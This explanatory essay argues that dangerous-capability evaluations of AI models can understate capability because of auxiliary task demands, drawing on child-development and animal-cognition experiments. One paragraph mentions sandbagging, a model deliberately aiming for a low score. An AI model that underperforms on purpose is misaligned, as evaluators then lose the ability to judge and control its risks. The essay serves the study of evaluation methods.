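# Auxiliary task demands and underestimated capability in dangerous-capability evaluations

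## Why a failed test does not show that a capability is missing

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone build a weapon. AI developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and some governments and outside researchers run their own. A high score is a reason to strengthen safeguards or hold the model back, while a low score favours release. But a model can score low for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested, much as a child who knows the answer can fail an exam by misreading the instructions.

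Most of the models concerned are language models, large neural networks that take in text and continue it one token at a time. A token is typically a word or part of a word. The prompt is the text that someone gives the model to work from. A language model on its own only produces text, so to let it act, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness. The scaffold is ordinary code that builds the prompts, passes the model's commands to outside tools, keeps track of what has happened so far and sends the results back to the model for its next step. The model and scaffold together make an agent.

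Evaluators always test a model in a particular setup. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the setup includes how testers access the model, its settings, the tools it has and the limit on how many tokens it may use. Changing any of these can change the score while the model stays the same. Elicitation is the work of finding the setup, or the extra training, that brings out a model's best performance. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), names prompt engineering, further training and tool use as ways to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The reviewers criticized the policy for never comparing this effort with what an actual attacker would put in. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that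 leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Developers do base release decisions on these results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's pre-release testing, sorts the biological tests by the level of danger they bear on, "High" or "Critical". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model above a threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and below a threshold for help with novel ones. One reason for the lower placement is that the model "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below the same threshold, a judgment Anthropic had made "with some uncertainty". These weaknesses may well be real limits, but a score alone cannot settle whether they are.

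### Competence and performance

The vocabulary for this problem comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, but nobody concludes from them that the speaker does not know the language. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker, free from memory limits, distraction and slips of attention. In real speakers, competence is one of several causes of behaviour, so linguists have to infer competence from behaviour.

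The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does, to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). English speakers lose track of an English sentence that nests one clause inside another inside a third, and they also fail to follow a sentence in Mandarin. The two failures look alike from outside, but the first happens because they run out of working memory and the second because they do not know Mandarin.

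One way to tell whether a failure comes from a missing capability or from an obstacle in the test is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Sometimes the subject still fails. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to talk, but that might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among humans and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone considers this a case where removing the obstacle made it safer to conclude that the capacity was missing.

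Whether language models "know" anything is disputed. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word and distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes a test by cheating or a competent student panics and fails. Millière and Rathkopf observe that AI researchers worry almost exclusively about performance without competence. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent example. It gives models ordering problems, varies the presentation while keeping the logic fixed, and does not count a model as competent if it fails on some of the variants.

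Requiring a model to succeed across different wordings of a task is a sensible standard for claiming that it can reason. The standard is too strict for safety, because an attacker needs only one wording that gets the model to break into a network.

### Demand and difficulty

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires for success that is not part of the capability under test. It is easy to confuse with difficulty. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, separate the two with a test of arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so a wrong answer is still evidence about arithmetic. Putting a sum with small numbers into a story about train tickets adds an auxiliary demand, because the pupil also has to read the story, pick out the figures and work out what to do with them. A wrong answer may then come from any of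 those steps.

A test with low task demands is not necessarily lenient. Hu and Frank call such a test "purer". It has better construct validity, meaning that it comes closer to measuring what its designers wanted to measure. A change of setting can also raise scores as well as lower them. For example, a familiar story can help a model, and its score then overstates its capability.

Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity in question. In safety testing, people argue about the second condition. Suppose a model has to find a flaw in a program and then send its commands in the exact format a scaffold accepts. If the worry is that the model will advise a competent hacker, the format is auxiliary, because the hacker will enter the commands. If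 the worry is that the model will attack a network by itself, operating a computer is part of the capability, and a model that cannot do it is less dangerous. The quirks of a particular scaffold are auxiliary in both cases. An evaluator who treats every obstacle as auxiliary will credit models with dangerous capabilities they lack.

### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

Concluding from a failed test that a model lacks a capability requires two premises. The first is that a model with the capability would pass if nothing else got in the way, and the second is that nothing else did. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the second premise, which is easy to leave unstated and which the failure itself does not support. Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of skipping this premise "auxiliary oversight".

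*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, argues that a failed test supports the conclusion that a capability is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. Its example is the trouble models had counting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, in which case the mistake is more like a failure of perception than of reasoning.

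Small obstacles add up quickly. Suppose a model succeeds at the dangerous step of some task 80% of the time, but the test also makes it pass five auxiliary steps, such as reading a file or formatting an answer, and it manages each of those 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through everything is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.47.

Suppose a model succeeds at the skill being tested 80% of the time, but the test also requires five auxiliary steps, each of which the model completes 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and all of them must succeed, the model scores 47%. The score understates the capability by about two fifths, even though no single auxiliary step looks like much of a problem. With ten such steps, the score is 28%.

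The assumption that the steps are independent is often false. A run in which the model misunderstands its tools will probably go wrong at several steps. If the five auxiliary steps always succeed or fail together, the score is 72%. With no assumption about how the steps are related, the same success rates allow any score from 30% to 80%. The calculation also allows only one try per step, while many agents can notice an error and try again. A single independent retry at each auxiliary step raises the score to about 76%. On the other hand, a model that uses much of its token budget on file formats has less left for the dangerous step, so its 80% success rate there may fall. The 90% success rate on auxiliary steps also differs between models. Hu and Frank found that the demand gap, the difference in score between a low-demand and a high-demand test of the same capability, is larger for models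 with fewer parameters and less training.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses two rates to calculate how much a failed test should change an evaluator's estimate. The first, *q*₁, is the rate at which a test procedure produces dangerous behaviour in an unsafe model, and the second, *q*₀, is the rate at which it does so in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). If both rates are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the failure provides no evidence. In the example, if the evaluator starts at even odds and a safe model never passes, one failure on a test without auxiliary steps lowers the probability that the model has the capability to about 17%. With the five steps, one failure lowers it only to about 35%, so an evaluator who overlooks them will report too low a probability.

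Repeating the test helps only when the failures are due to chance. If the model writes its answer in a form that the scoring program always rejects, a hundred runs produce a hundred failures and no more information than one. To learn the real value of *q*₁, evaluators need to run the same test on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. The first model to acquire a capability has no predecessor that can serve as this control. A stronger model brought in later may also complete auxiliary steps that the original failed, which would make the test seem better at detecting the capability than it was.

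### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

Task demands are only one of the factors that can make a model's performance fall short of its competence. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models.

Task demands come from the way a test is set up. Millière and Rathkopf cite a comparison in which people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

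A model can fail a test because limits on test-time computation restrict how much processing it can do before it answers, just as a student might fail to solve a problem mentally but solve it on paper. The usual remedy is to let the model write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can go over a problem repeatedly without writing anything. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the something "were too big". After a few passes the model favoured "jars", but after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", although neither the question nor the model's parameters had changed.

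A model can fail a test because mechanisms inside it interfere with each other. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network formed a general method for doing the sums while it was still getting new ones wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier got in the way. Its scores improved once further training had removed the memorised answers. Whether a model with such interference "has" the capability is debatable. For safety, it matters more whether someone with access to the model could remove the interference, and a little further training may be enough.

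Millière and Rathkopf argue that the most direct way to diagnose any of these is to look inside the model. In practice, that is seldom possible. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that such work requires access to a model's parameters and that most of it covers small models and narrow tasks. Evaluators mostly have to change the test and see whether the score changes, as psychologists do with infants.

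Refusals and deliberate underperformance can also cause low scores, but they need different remedies. In a refusal, the model or a filter around it withholds help by design, so the score measures the safeguard rather than the capability behind it. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, filters screened every prompt to that model, and in Anthropic's own apps a weaker model answered the flagged ones, so testers who did not search the logs were partly grading the weaker model. In deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, the model aims for a low score, so simplifying the test may not reveal the capability.

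### The price of a missed capability

When a model scores too low on an ordinary benchmark, its developer looks for the cause, such as a badly worded prompt or a broken tool, because it wants to look good. If nobody finds the cause, the harm is a lower place in a ranking. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a low score lets the developer release the model without extra safeguards, so it has little commercial reason to ask whether the score should have been higher.

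After release, users can keep looking for a better setup for months, whereas the test team may have had only days. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has observed that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation, according to *Frontier Lag*. Users can also retry a task. A model that completes the six-step task 47% of the time has about an 85% chance of completing it at least once in three independent attempts. If the developer has published the model's parameters for download, nobody can take them back.

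Overestimating a capability also does harm, because it can delay releases and lead to filters that block legitimate biologists and security researchers. But a developer can loosen a filter the following week. Evaluators therefore have reason to act before a model reaches the danger threshold, and some do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one developer's cyber tests, in which the model reached neither of the two capability levels tested but still triggered an early-warning alert for one of them.

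## Children who fail one test and pass a simpler one

Child psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested an AI model. A four-year-old who gives a wrong answer may lack the concept being tested, or may have misunderstood what the adult wanted to know. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by building simpler tests of the same concept, and children have often passed them. Critics have replied that the simpler tests measure something else, and some of their objections have merit.

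### The naughty teddy

The psychologist Jean Piaget studied conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its arrangement changes. In the number version of his task, an adult lays out two equal rows of counters and asks whether they have the same number. The child says yes. The adult then spreads one row into a longer line and asks again, and young children typically say that the longer row now has more. Children begin to conserve at about seven, according to Gross's *Conservation experiments*. Piaget attributed the earlier failures to the child's thinking. He believed that young children focus too much on the change and miss what has stayed the same, according to a lesson on the task from the video journal JoVE.

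But the child may give the wrong answer because of how the adult asks the question. The adult asks it once, gets the right answer, deliberately moves some counters and then asks it again. People usually repeat a question because the first answer was wrong or because something relevant has changed. A child who knows this may conclude that the adult is now asking about the length of the row, and say "That one has more" to mean that it is longer.

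James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson tested this explanation in *Conservation Accidents* (1974). They gave number and length tasks to 80 children aged between four years two months and six years three months. In one condition, the experimenter rearranged the materials on purpose, as Piaget had. In the other, a "naughty teddy" messed them up, so the change looked like an accident. Of the 80 children, 13 (16%) conserved when the experimenter made the change and 50 (63%) when the teddy did.

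With the teddy, the adult still asks twice but has an innocent reason to ask again, since anyone might want to check the counters after an accident. To find out how much the repetition itself matters, Samuel and Bryant dropped one of the questions in *Asking Only One Question in the Conservation Experiment* (1984), a study of 252 children between five and eight and a half. Children generally did better when they heard the question only after the change, according to a classroom summary by ShortCutsTV (2011), and Samuel and Bryant concluded that asking twice leads children who can conserve to make mistakes.

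The improvement was small, however. Five-year-olds failed an average of 7.3 out of 12 trials with one question and 8.5 with two, so repetition explains some of the failures at that age but not most. The improvement also may not come from what children infer about the adult, because a child's first answer might interfere with the second.

The teddy experiment also has a flaw. The teddy never adds or removes counters, so the right answer doesn't change after the accident. A child who was watching the teddy instead of the counters can pass by saying "the same" again.

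Chris Moore and Douglas Frye tested this possibility in *The Effect of Experimenter's Intention on the Child's Understanding of Conservation* (1986) by adding trials in which the number really did change. If the teddy merely removes a misunderstanding, children should notice a missing counter at least as well when he takes it as when an adult does. But they were worse at noticing when the teddy took it, tending to answer as if nothing had happened. Moore and Frye concluded that he was distracting them.

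### Four steps for testing a suspected demand

Between them, these experiments contain a procedure for finding out whether an auxiliary task demand caused a failure:

1. Name the suspected demand. "The task is confusing" is too vague to act on. "The adult's deliberate rearrangement suggests that the question is now about length" tells an experimenter what to change.
2. Change that demand and nothing else. McGarrigle and Donaldson kept the materials and the question and changed who disturbed them. Even this altered two things, because a teddy on the loose is more exciting than an adult's hand.
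3. Keep the target capability in the task. The child should still need to understand that moving counters around leaves their number alone.
4. Add a control in which the correct answer changes. Once the teddy has taken a counter, "the same" is wrong, and a child who says it out of habit or inattention fails.

The fourth step checks whether the experimenter succeeded at the third, and it can change the size of a result considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of children said "the same" after the teddy had removed a counter, and that none said so after an adult had removed one. Subtracting these mistaken answers from the original pass rates would leave about 33% for the teddy version and 16% for the standard one, reducing the teddy version's advantage from about 46 percentage points to about 16.

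A child who fails the control may still understand number, having been too distracted by the teddy to see a counter disappear. Moore and Frye's result therefore removes a reason to credit some of the 50 children with conservation, but it does not show that they lack it. Nor does it affect the improvement Samuel and Bryant found, which involved no teddy. Piaget's task probably does underestimate some children, but by less than a comparison of 50 with 13 suggests.

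Researchers have applied the same reasoning to animals, and when an animal fails a test, they usually suspect the apparatus. Hu and Frank applied the idea of task demands from child psychology to language models. The next dispute among child psychologists is harder to settle because the simpler tests differ much more from the original.

### Where will Maxi look?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people want, know and believe, and to use this to predict their behaviour. Psychologists often test for it with false beliefs, because a child who looks only at the facts will then make the wrong prediction. If the person's belief were true, the child could predict correctly without considering the belief at all.

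Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1983). A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. Wimmer and Perner told children two stories of this kind. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered both correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. To check whether forgetting explained the wrong answers, they also asked where the chocolate had been at the start, and most of the children who were wrong about Maxi could remember.

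Younger children do worse than they would by guessing, because they reliably point to where the object really is. Wimmer and Perner concluded that the ability to represent another person's false belief emerges at around four to six. Other researchers suspected that the question itself made the task too hard for younger children. To answer it, a child has to understand what the adult is asking, remember the question, choose a reply and resist the urge to point to the object's real location.

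Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon got rid of the question altogether. In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (2005) they used the violation-of-expectation method, which relies on infants looking longer at events that surprise them. Their 56 infants watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. What happened next depended on the group:

- The toy stayed in the green box, and the actor knew it.
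- The toy moved to a yellow box while the actor watched.
- The toy moved to the yellow box while the actor could not see.
- The actor saw the toy move to the yellow box, but it went back to the green box after she had stopped watching.

The actor then reached into one of the boxes. Infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she should not have expected the toy, given what she had seen.

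This design includes a control in which the correct answer changes. The toy ends up in the yellow box whether or not the actor watches it move there, but she should reach for yellow if she watched and for green if she did not. An infant who expected people to reach for wherever the toy is would show the same looking pattern in both cases, so the result rules out that explanation.

Some simple rules could still explain the infants' behaviour. Infants might expect people to go back to where they last saw a thing, or they might have learned to associate the actor, the toy and a particular box. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) suggest that infants could also pass some of these tests by tracking only whether a person knows something. An infant could expect someone who doesn't know where the toy is to look in the wrong place, without understanding that the person has a false belief.

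Infants can do little besides look, as Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) note, and psychologists have long worried about how to interpret a longer look. Kunin and colleagues gathered 76 studies of 1,899 infants to compare two possible causes, an event that violates the infant's expectations and one that is only visually new.

### Putting the question back

If the question is the obstacle, toddlers should be able to answer it once it becomes easy enough. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) set out to show this in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*. Such evidence matters for the dispute because a toddler's pointing in reply to a spoken question is less open to interpretation than an infant's staring.

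In earlier attempts, someone took the object away to an unknown place so that children would not be tempted to point at it. This raised the scores of children aged three and under, but only to chance level, the score they would get by guessing. In *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?*, a reply to the new experiments, Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger (2017) treat results with these easier tasks as a challenge to the view that processing demands cause the failures. Setoh and colleagues thought that toddlers were still overloaded because they had to work out a reply while doing everything else, and that practice might help.

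In their picture-book story, Emma finds an apple in one of two containers, moves it to the other and goes out to play. Her brother Ethan takes the apple away. Emma comes back, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Emma look for her apple?" During the story, the toddler also answers two practice questions. For one of them, the experimenter shows an apple and a banana and asks where Emma's apple is. The practice gets the child used to hearing a "where" question and pointing at one of two pictures, without giving any help with Emma's belief.

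| Practice before the test question | Where the apple ends up | Toddlers who pointed to the correct container |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions, each with two pictures | Taken away | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Two questions, each with one picture | Taken away | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| One question (33-month-olds only) | Taken away | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| No questions | Taken away | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Two questions, each with two pictures (33-month-olds only) | In the other container | 7 of 32 (22%) |

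With full practice and no apple in sight, toddlers did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When Ethan instead left the apple in the other container, they did clearly worse than 50%, with or without practice, which fits the idea that they could not resist pointing at the apple. Setoh and colleagues concluded that toddlers already understand false beliefs and that early failures come from the demands of the task.

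The evidence that practice made the difference is weaker than the percentages make it seem. If practice had no effect, a gap at least as large as 25 against 19 out of 32 would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the younger half of the toddlers, at around 30 months, of whom 13 of 16 succeeded after practising with two pictures and only 6 of 16 after practising with one. Setoh and colleagues also excluded 24 toddlers who did not point when asked, so the success rates apply only to children who could already manage that part of the task.

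A more serious problem is that the successful version has no control in which the correct answer changes. With the apple gone, the container where Emma thinks it is is also the last place the toddler knew it to be. A toddler with no idea about Emma's beliefs, who hears "where" and "apple" and points to the apple's last known place, would get the answer right. The same toddler would get it wrong when Ethan leaves the apple in the other container. The results closely fit this explanation. In the best version, 25 of 32 toddlers pointed to the apple's last known place, and 25 of 32 also did so in the version with the apple still there.

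The chance-level results do not settle the matter either, since a toddler who is confused by the question will have trouble following even a simple rule. A better control would have Ethan move the apple from one container to the other before taking it away. Emma would watch the move for half the children and be outside for the other half. Children who follow her beliefs should point to the new container if she watched and to the old one if she did not. Children who go by the apple's last known place should point to the new container whether or not she watched.

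Without such a control, the case for an early understanding of false beliefs depends heavily on tests in which infants and toddlers don't have to answer any questions. Researchers have since found problems with those tests too.

### Failed replications

Many of the later experiments measure anticipatory looking, meaning where a child looks just before a person acts. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra published the best known in 2007, in which 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first towards the place where an actor falsely believed a toy to be. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)*, Hernik, Kampis and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the original films and 160 children aged 24 to 26 months, but did not find the effect. The team included two of the original researchers and had fixed its plan in advance.

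Other replications have failed too. In the doctoral thesis *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, Zimmer (2025) cites a survey by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy of 65 attempts to reproduce such findings. Failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones, regardless of method.

This does not by itself show that toddlers don't understand false beliefs, because many children in these studies also failed to anticipate anything in the warm-up trials, where the actor goes after something in plain view. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reported the same problem. If a child does not look ahead even when no false belief is involved, failing to do so in the main trial can't show whether the child understands false beliefs. Evaluators who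 test an AI model without a positive control likewise can't tell whether a failure means the model lacks the capability. Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy (2018), replying to defenders of the early findings, called it "an open question" whether infants have a full theory of mind, and urged researchers to work together to answer it.

This led to ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of laboratories around the world that includes Baillargeon, Perner and Southgate, who have been on different sides of the dispute. The group decided to test first whether toddlers take into account what another creature knows, which is easier than reasoning about false beliefs.

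The animated film shows a bear chasing a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. In the warm-up trials, the mouse hides in one of the boxes and the bear follows it there. In the main trial, the mouse hides in one box and then switches to the other. The bear either watches both moves or stands outside with its back turned and misses them. The bear then enters the tunnel, the picture freezes for four seconds, and an eye tracker records which exit the viewer looks at. The mouse does the same things in both versions, so only the bear's knowledge should change what a viewer expects.

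*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. This time, both groups looked ahead to the correct exit in the warm-up trials. In the main trial, the adults behaved as predicted. They spent about 58% of their looking time on the exit near the mouse when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38% when it did not, according to the statistical model in Zimmer's manuscript.

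The toddlers did the reverse, looking at the mouse's exit about 56% of the time when the bear knew and about 66% when it did not. This result fits neither toddlers who ignored the bear's knowledge, who should have looked the same way in both versions, nor toddlers who understood it, who should have resembled the adults. Nobody yet knows what in the film caused the difference.

The team offers several after-the-fact explanations. The trial in which the bear knows may demand too much attention, because the toddler has to follow the bear out and back in as well as the mouse. Toddlers glanced between the two animals less often than adults while the mouse was switching boxes, but those who glanced more did not anticipate any better, which counts against this idea. The longer delay in the trial where the bear does not know may have made toddlers forget the first hiding place, but then older toddlers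 should have done better, and they did not. Toddlers may also not have realised that the bear could see nothing when its back was turned, since it was still visible in the doorway.

Another suggestion is that the toddlers understood more than the test requires. Perhaps they knew that the bear was ignorant, assumed that the mouse knew this too, and watched the mouse's exit because they expected the mouse to give a signal and continue the game. The same looking times might therefore come from toddlers who lost track of the story or followed it unusually well. Researchers can explain almost any result by appealing to hidden demands until someone changes the demand and tests again.

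The experiment did not include a false belief, so it does not directly contradict Onishi and Baillargeon or Setoh and colleagues, but it does weaken the case for anticipatory looking as a purer test at this age. Testing more toddlers would not help much, because it is unclear what the looks mean. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded from a decade of ManyBabies projects that the methods had limits that larger samples could not overcome. Some findings in those projects replicated well and others did not.

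The ManyBabies 2 team wants to simplify the film by keeping the bear in the scene throughout. When the bear is supposed to miss the mouse's moves, its view would be blocked or it would fall asleep. A follow-up project is already measuring how toddlers' pupils respond after they see what the bear does, so the toddlers don't have to predict it. If toddlers distinguish a bear that knows from one that does not in either of these tests, the original film was probably too demanding for them. If they keep looking longer at the mouse's exit when the bear knows nothing, even in the simpler film, it will be hard to defend divided attention as the explanation.

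## Animal experiments in which the apparatus caused the failure

Experimenters can't explain a task to a dog, so they have to build an apparatus, hide food and infer what the dog knows from where it searches. A dog distracted by the apparatus may make the same choices as a dog that lacks the ability being tested. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have dealt with this problem for more than a century.

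### Dogs and the misleading container

Object permanence is the understanding that a thing continues to exist when it is out of sight. Piaget devised two tests of it. In the visible displacement test, the experimenter hides a toy in one of several boxes while the child watches, and children pass at about 12 months. In the harder invisible displacement test, the experimenter puts the toy in a small container, moves the container to one of the boxes, leaves the toy there unseen and then shows the child the empty container. The child has to work out which box the toy is in, which most children can do by the age of two.

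Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, cite dogs as an animal whose ability was underestimated. They write that early studies concluded dogs lacked object permanence because they did badly on invisible displacement, and that later research found the container had distracted them. Lea and Osthaus (2018), in *In what sense are dogs special?*, give a more complicated history, in which the early experimenters credited dogs with passing Piaget's hardest level and the doubts came later.

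Some of those doubts came from a 2004 experiment by Emma Collier-Baker, Joanne Davis and Thomas Suddendorf. Their dogs found the toy only when the empty container ended up next to the right box. Toddlers did equally well wherever the container stood. A dog that just goes to the box beside the container will pass with one layout and fail with the other, without tracking the toy in either case.

But a dog might know where the toy is and still be drawn to the container. Corsin Müller and colleagues tested this in 2014 by adding a container to visible displacement, a task dogs normally pass, in which they can see where the object ends up. The dogs searched less accurately when the experimenter used the container. Only two of the 42 dogs that started the study passed the control trials, in which the experimenter only pretended to leave the object in a box. Müller and colleagues suggested that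 the container was such a strong cue that it overrode what the dogs had seen. Alternatively, the dogs may have treated the object and the container as one thing because the two moved together.

The container therefore lowers dogs' scores even when the task doesn't require them to follow a hidden movement, so the old failures are weak evidence that dogs lack this ability. Showing that they have it would still require dogs to pass without the container.

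Thomas Zentall and his colleagues tested dogs with a beam that had a box at each end. They put food in one box while the dog watched, and then rotated the beam. Lea and Osthaus report that dogs searched the correct box, some even after a delay, but failed when the beam turned 180 degrees, which left the empty box where the full one had been. In *Comparing dogs and great apes in their ability to visually track object transpositions*, Rooijakkers, Kaminski and Call (2009) hid food under one of two cups and then moved the cups. Great apes succeeded in every condition, but dogs made a similar error, tending to go to the place where they had last seen the food, especially if a cup was still there.

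Zentall and Pattison (2016), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that dogs do understand invisible displacement. They relied partly on findings that dogs looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through an object behind it, and when an object seemed to have changed colour or size while hidden. Even if looking times are reliable here, these results concern whether dogs know that a hidden object still exists, and a dog could know that without being able to follow the object's movements. Lea and Osthaus note that most researchers are more cautious, and cite a review by Kelly Jaakkola that found evidence of understanding invisible displacement only in great apes. Müller and colleagues found a real fault in the test, but whether dogs have the capability is still disputed.

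### Chimpanzees and the trap tube

The trap-tube problem tests whether an animal understands what a hole does. Food lies inside a clear horizontal tube with a trap in its floor. To get the food, the animal has to insert a stick into the correct end of the tube and push the food out, away from the trap. In several studies, only one or two chimpanzees learned to do this.

In the trap problem, handling a stick takes effort unrelated to avoiding the trap. In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues (2009) gave eight chimpanzees a version that they could solve without a tool. All eight learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 trials.

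A second experiment separated the effect of the tool from the effect of practice. Fifteen chimpanzees worked on a new trap task, seven of whom had experience with the earlier apparatus. About half of each group, experienced and inexperienced, had to use a tool. Chimpanzees did better when they did not have to use a tool and when they had experience.

Having to use a tool had clearly concealed the chimpanzees' ability to learn to avoid traps. It is less clear whether they understood why food falls into a hole, because an animal can learn a great deal by trial and error in 40 to 100 trials. To test this, Seed and colleagues gave them two further tasks that shared no visual cue, so a chimpanzee that had only memorised what the right side looked like would fail. One of the eight transferred to both. Experience helped on the new task, which gives some support to the researchers' view that the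 animals had learned about the function of the parts, but one success in eight is weak evidence that chimpanzees in general have this understanding.

*Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task* (Girndt, Meier and Call, 2008) provides better evidence from a related task. The study tested 37 apes, including 20 chimpanzees. In the usual version of the task, two rakes already lie in position on a table, and the ape must pull the one that avoids a trap. When the apes instead received a single tool and chose where to insert it, about 80% succeeded on the first trial, before they could learn by trial and error. Guessing would have produced 50%.

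These apes were still using a tool, so "tool use" is too broad a description of what had held them back. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, Völter and Call (2014) looked for a more precise explanation. Their apes moved a reward through a maze with traps on several levels, some using their fingers and some using a stick. The apes that used their fingers did better. Völter and Call suggest that a stick overloads an ape because it has to track the stick's position relative to the food and the food's position relative to the trap at the same time. Apes that had already learned to avoid the traps did well enough with a stick. This suggests that the stick mainly interfered with learning, and that an experimenter who tested only apes new to the task would have wrongly concluded that they lacked the capability.

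### Control by systematic variation

Comparing two species makes the problem worse. If a rat learns a task and a fish does not, the fish may be less intelligent, or it may just have been less hungry. An experimenter cannot make sure the two are equally hungry, because nobody knows how long a fish must go without food to be as hungry as a rat that has missed one day's meals.

In the 1960s, the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed a way round this, which he called control by systematic variation. The experimenter tests fish at many levels of hunger instead of trying to make hunger equal between species. If the fish fail at every level, hunger does not explain the difference between the species. The experimenter can then do the same with the size of the reward, the time between trials and anything else that might matter.

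Bitterman applied this method to reversal learning. An animal first learns which of two options is rewarded. The experimenter then switches the options, and switches them again each time the animal has learned the change. Rats adapt faster with each reversal, but Bitterman's fish did not, and he took this to mean that the two species learn differently. Later experiments under other training conditions did produce improvement in goldfish, and Bitterman co-authored one of them. His method could rule out only the explanations he had thought to test.

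Experimenters can also test whether a suspected obstacle causes failure by imposing it on a species that usually succeeds. Dogs are better than chimpanzees at finding food under a cup that a person points to, and some researchers attribute this to domestication. But chimpanzees usually take the test inside a cage, for the experimenter's safety. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, therefore put dogs behind the bars of a child's playpen. In one study, the same dogs took the test with and without the barrier. The barrier did not affect how well they followed the pointing, but they more often failed to choose any cup when behind it. In the other study, separate groups of dogs took the test with and without the barrier, and those behind it did no better than chance. The results are mixed, but the barrier remains a plausible reason for some of the chimpanzees' failures,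 and comparisons between the species that ignore it are unreliable.

A change that seems likely to make a task harder can improve performance. In *Object Permanence in the Pigeon (Columba livia)*, pigeons did poorly on a version of the rotating-beam test when they could choose immediately, and training brought them only to about 70% correct on the simplest trials. The experimenters then made the birds wait five seconds between seeing the food hidden and choosing. The pigeons became much more accurate with training, even though a delay should make a memory task harder, and went on to do well on the 180-degree rotation that dogs had failed. Presumably the wait stopped them from pecking on impulse. An experimenter who tried only changes that seemed likely to make the task easier would have missed this.

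### Can a failure ever show that a capability is missing?

In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the British psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. He concluded that, humans aside, nobody had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any of these groups. Wherever one species had done worse, the task might have suited its senses, body or motivation less well. He proposed that researchers should assume all non-human vertebrates to be equally intelligent until someone showed otherwise.

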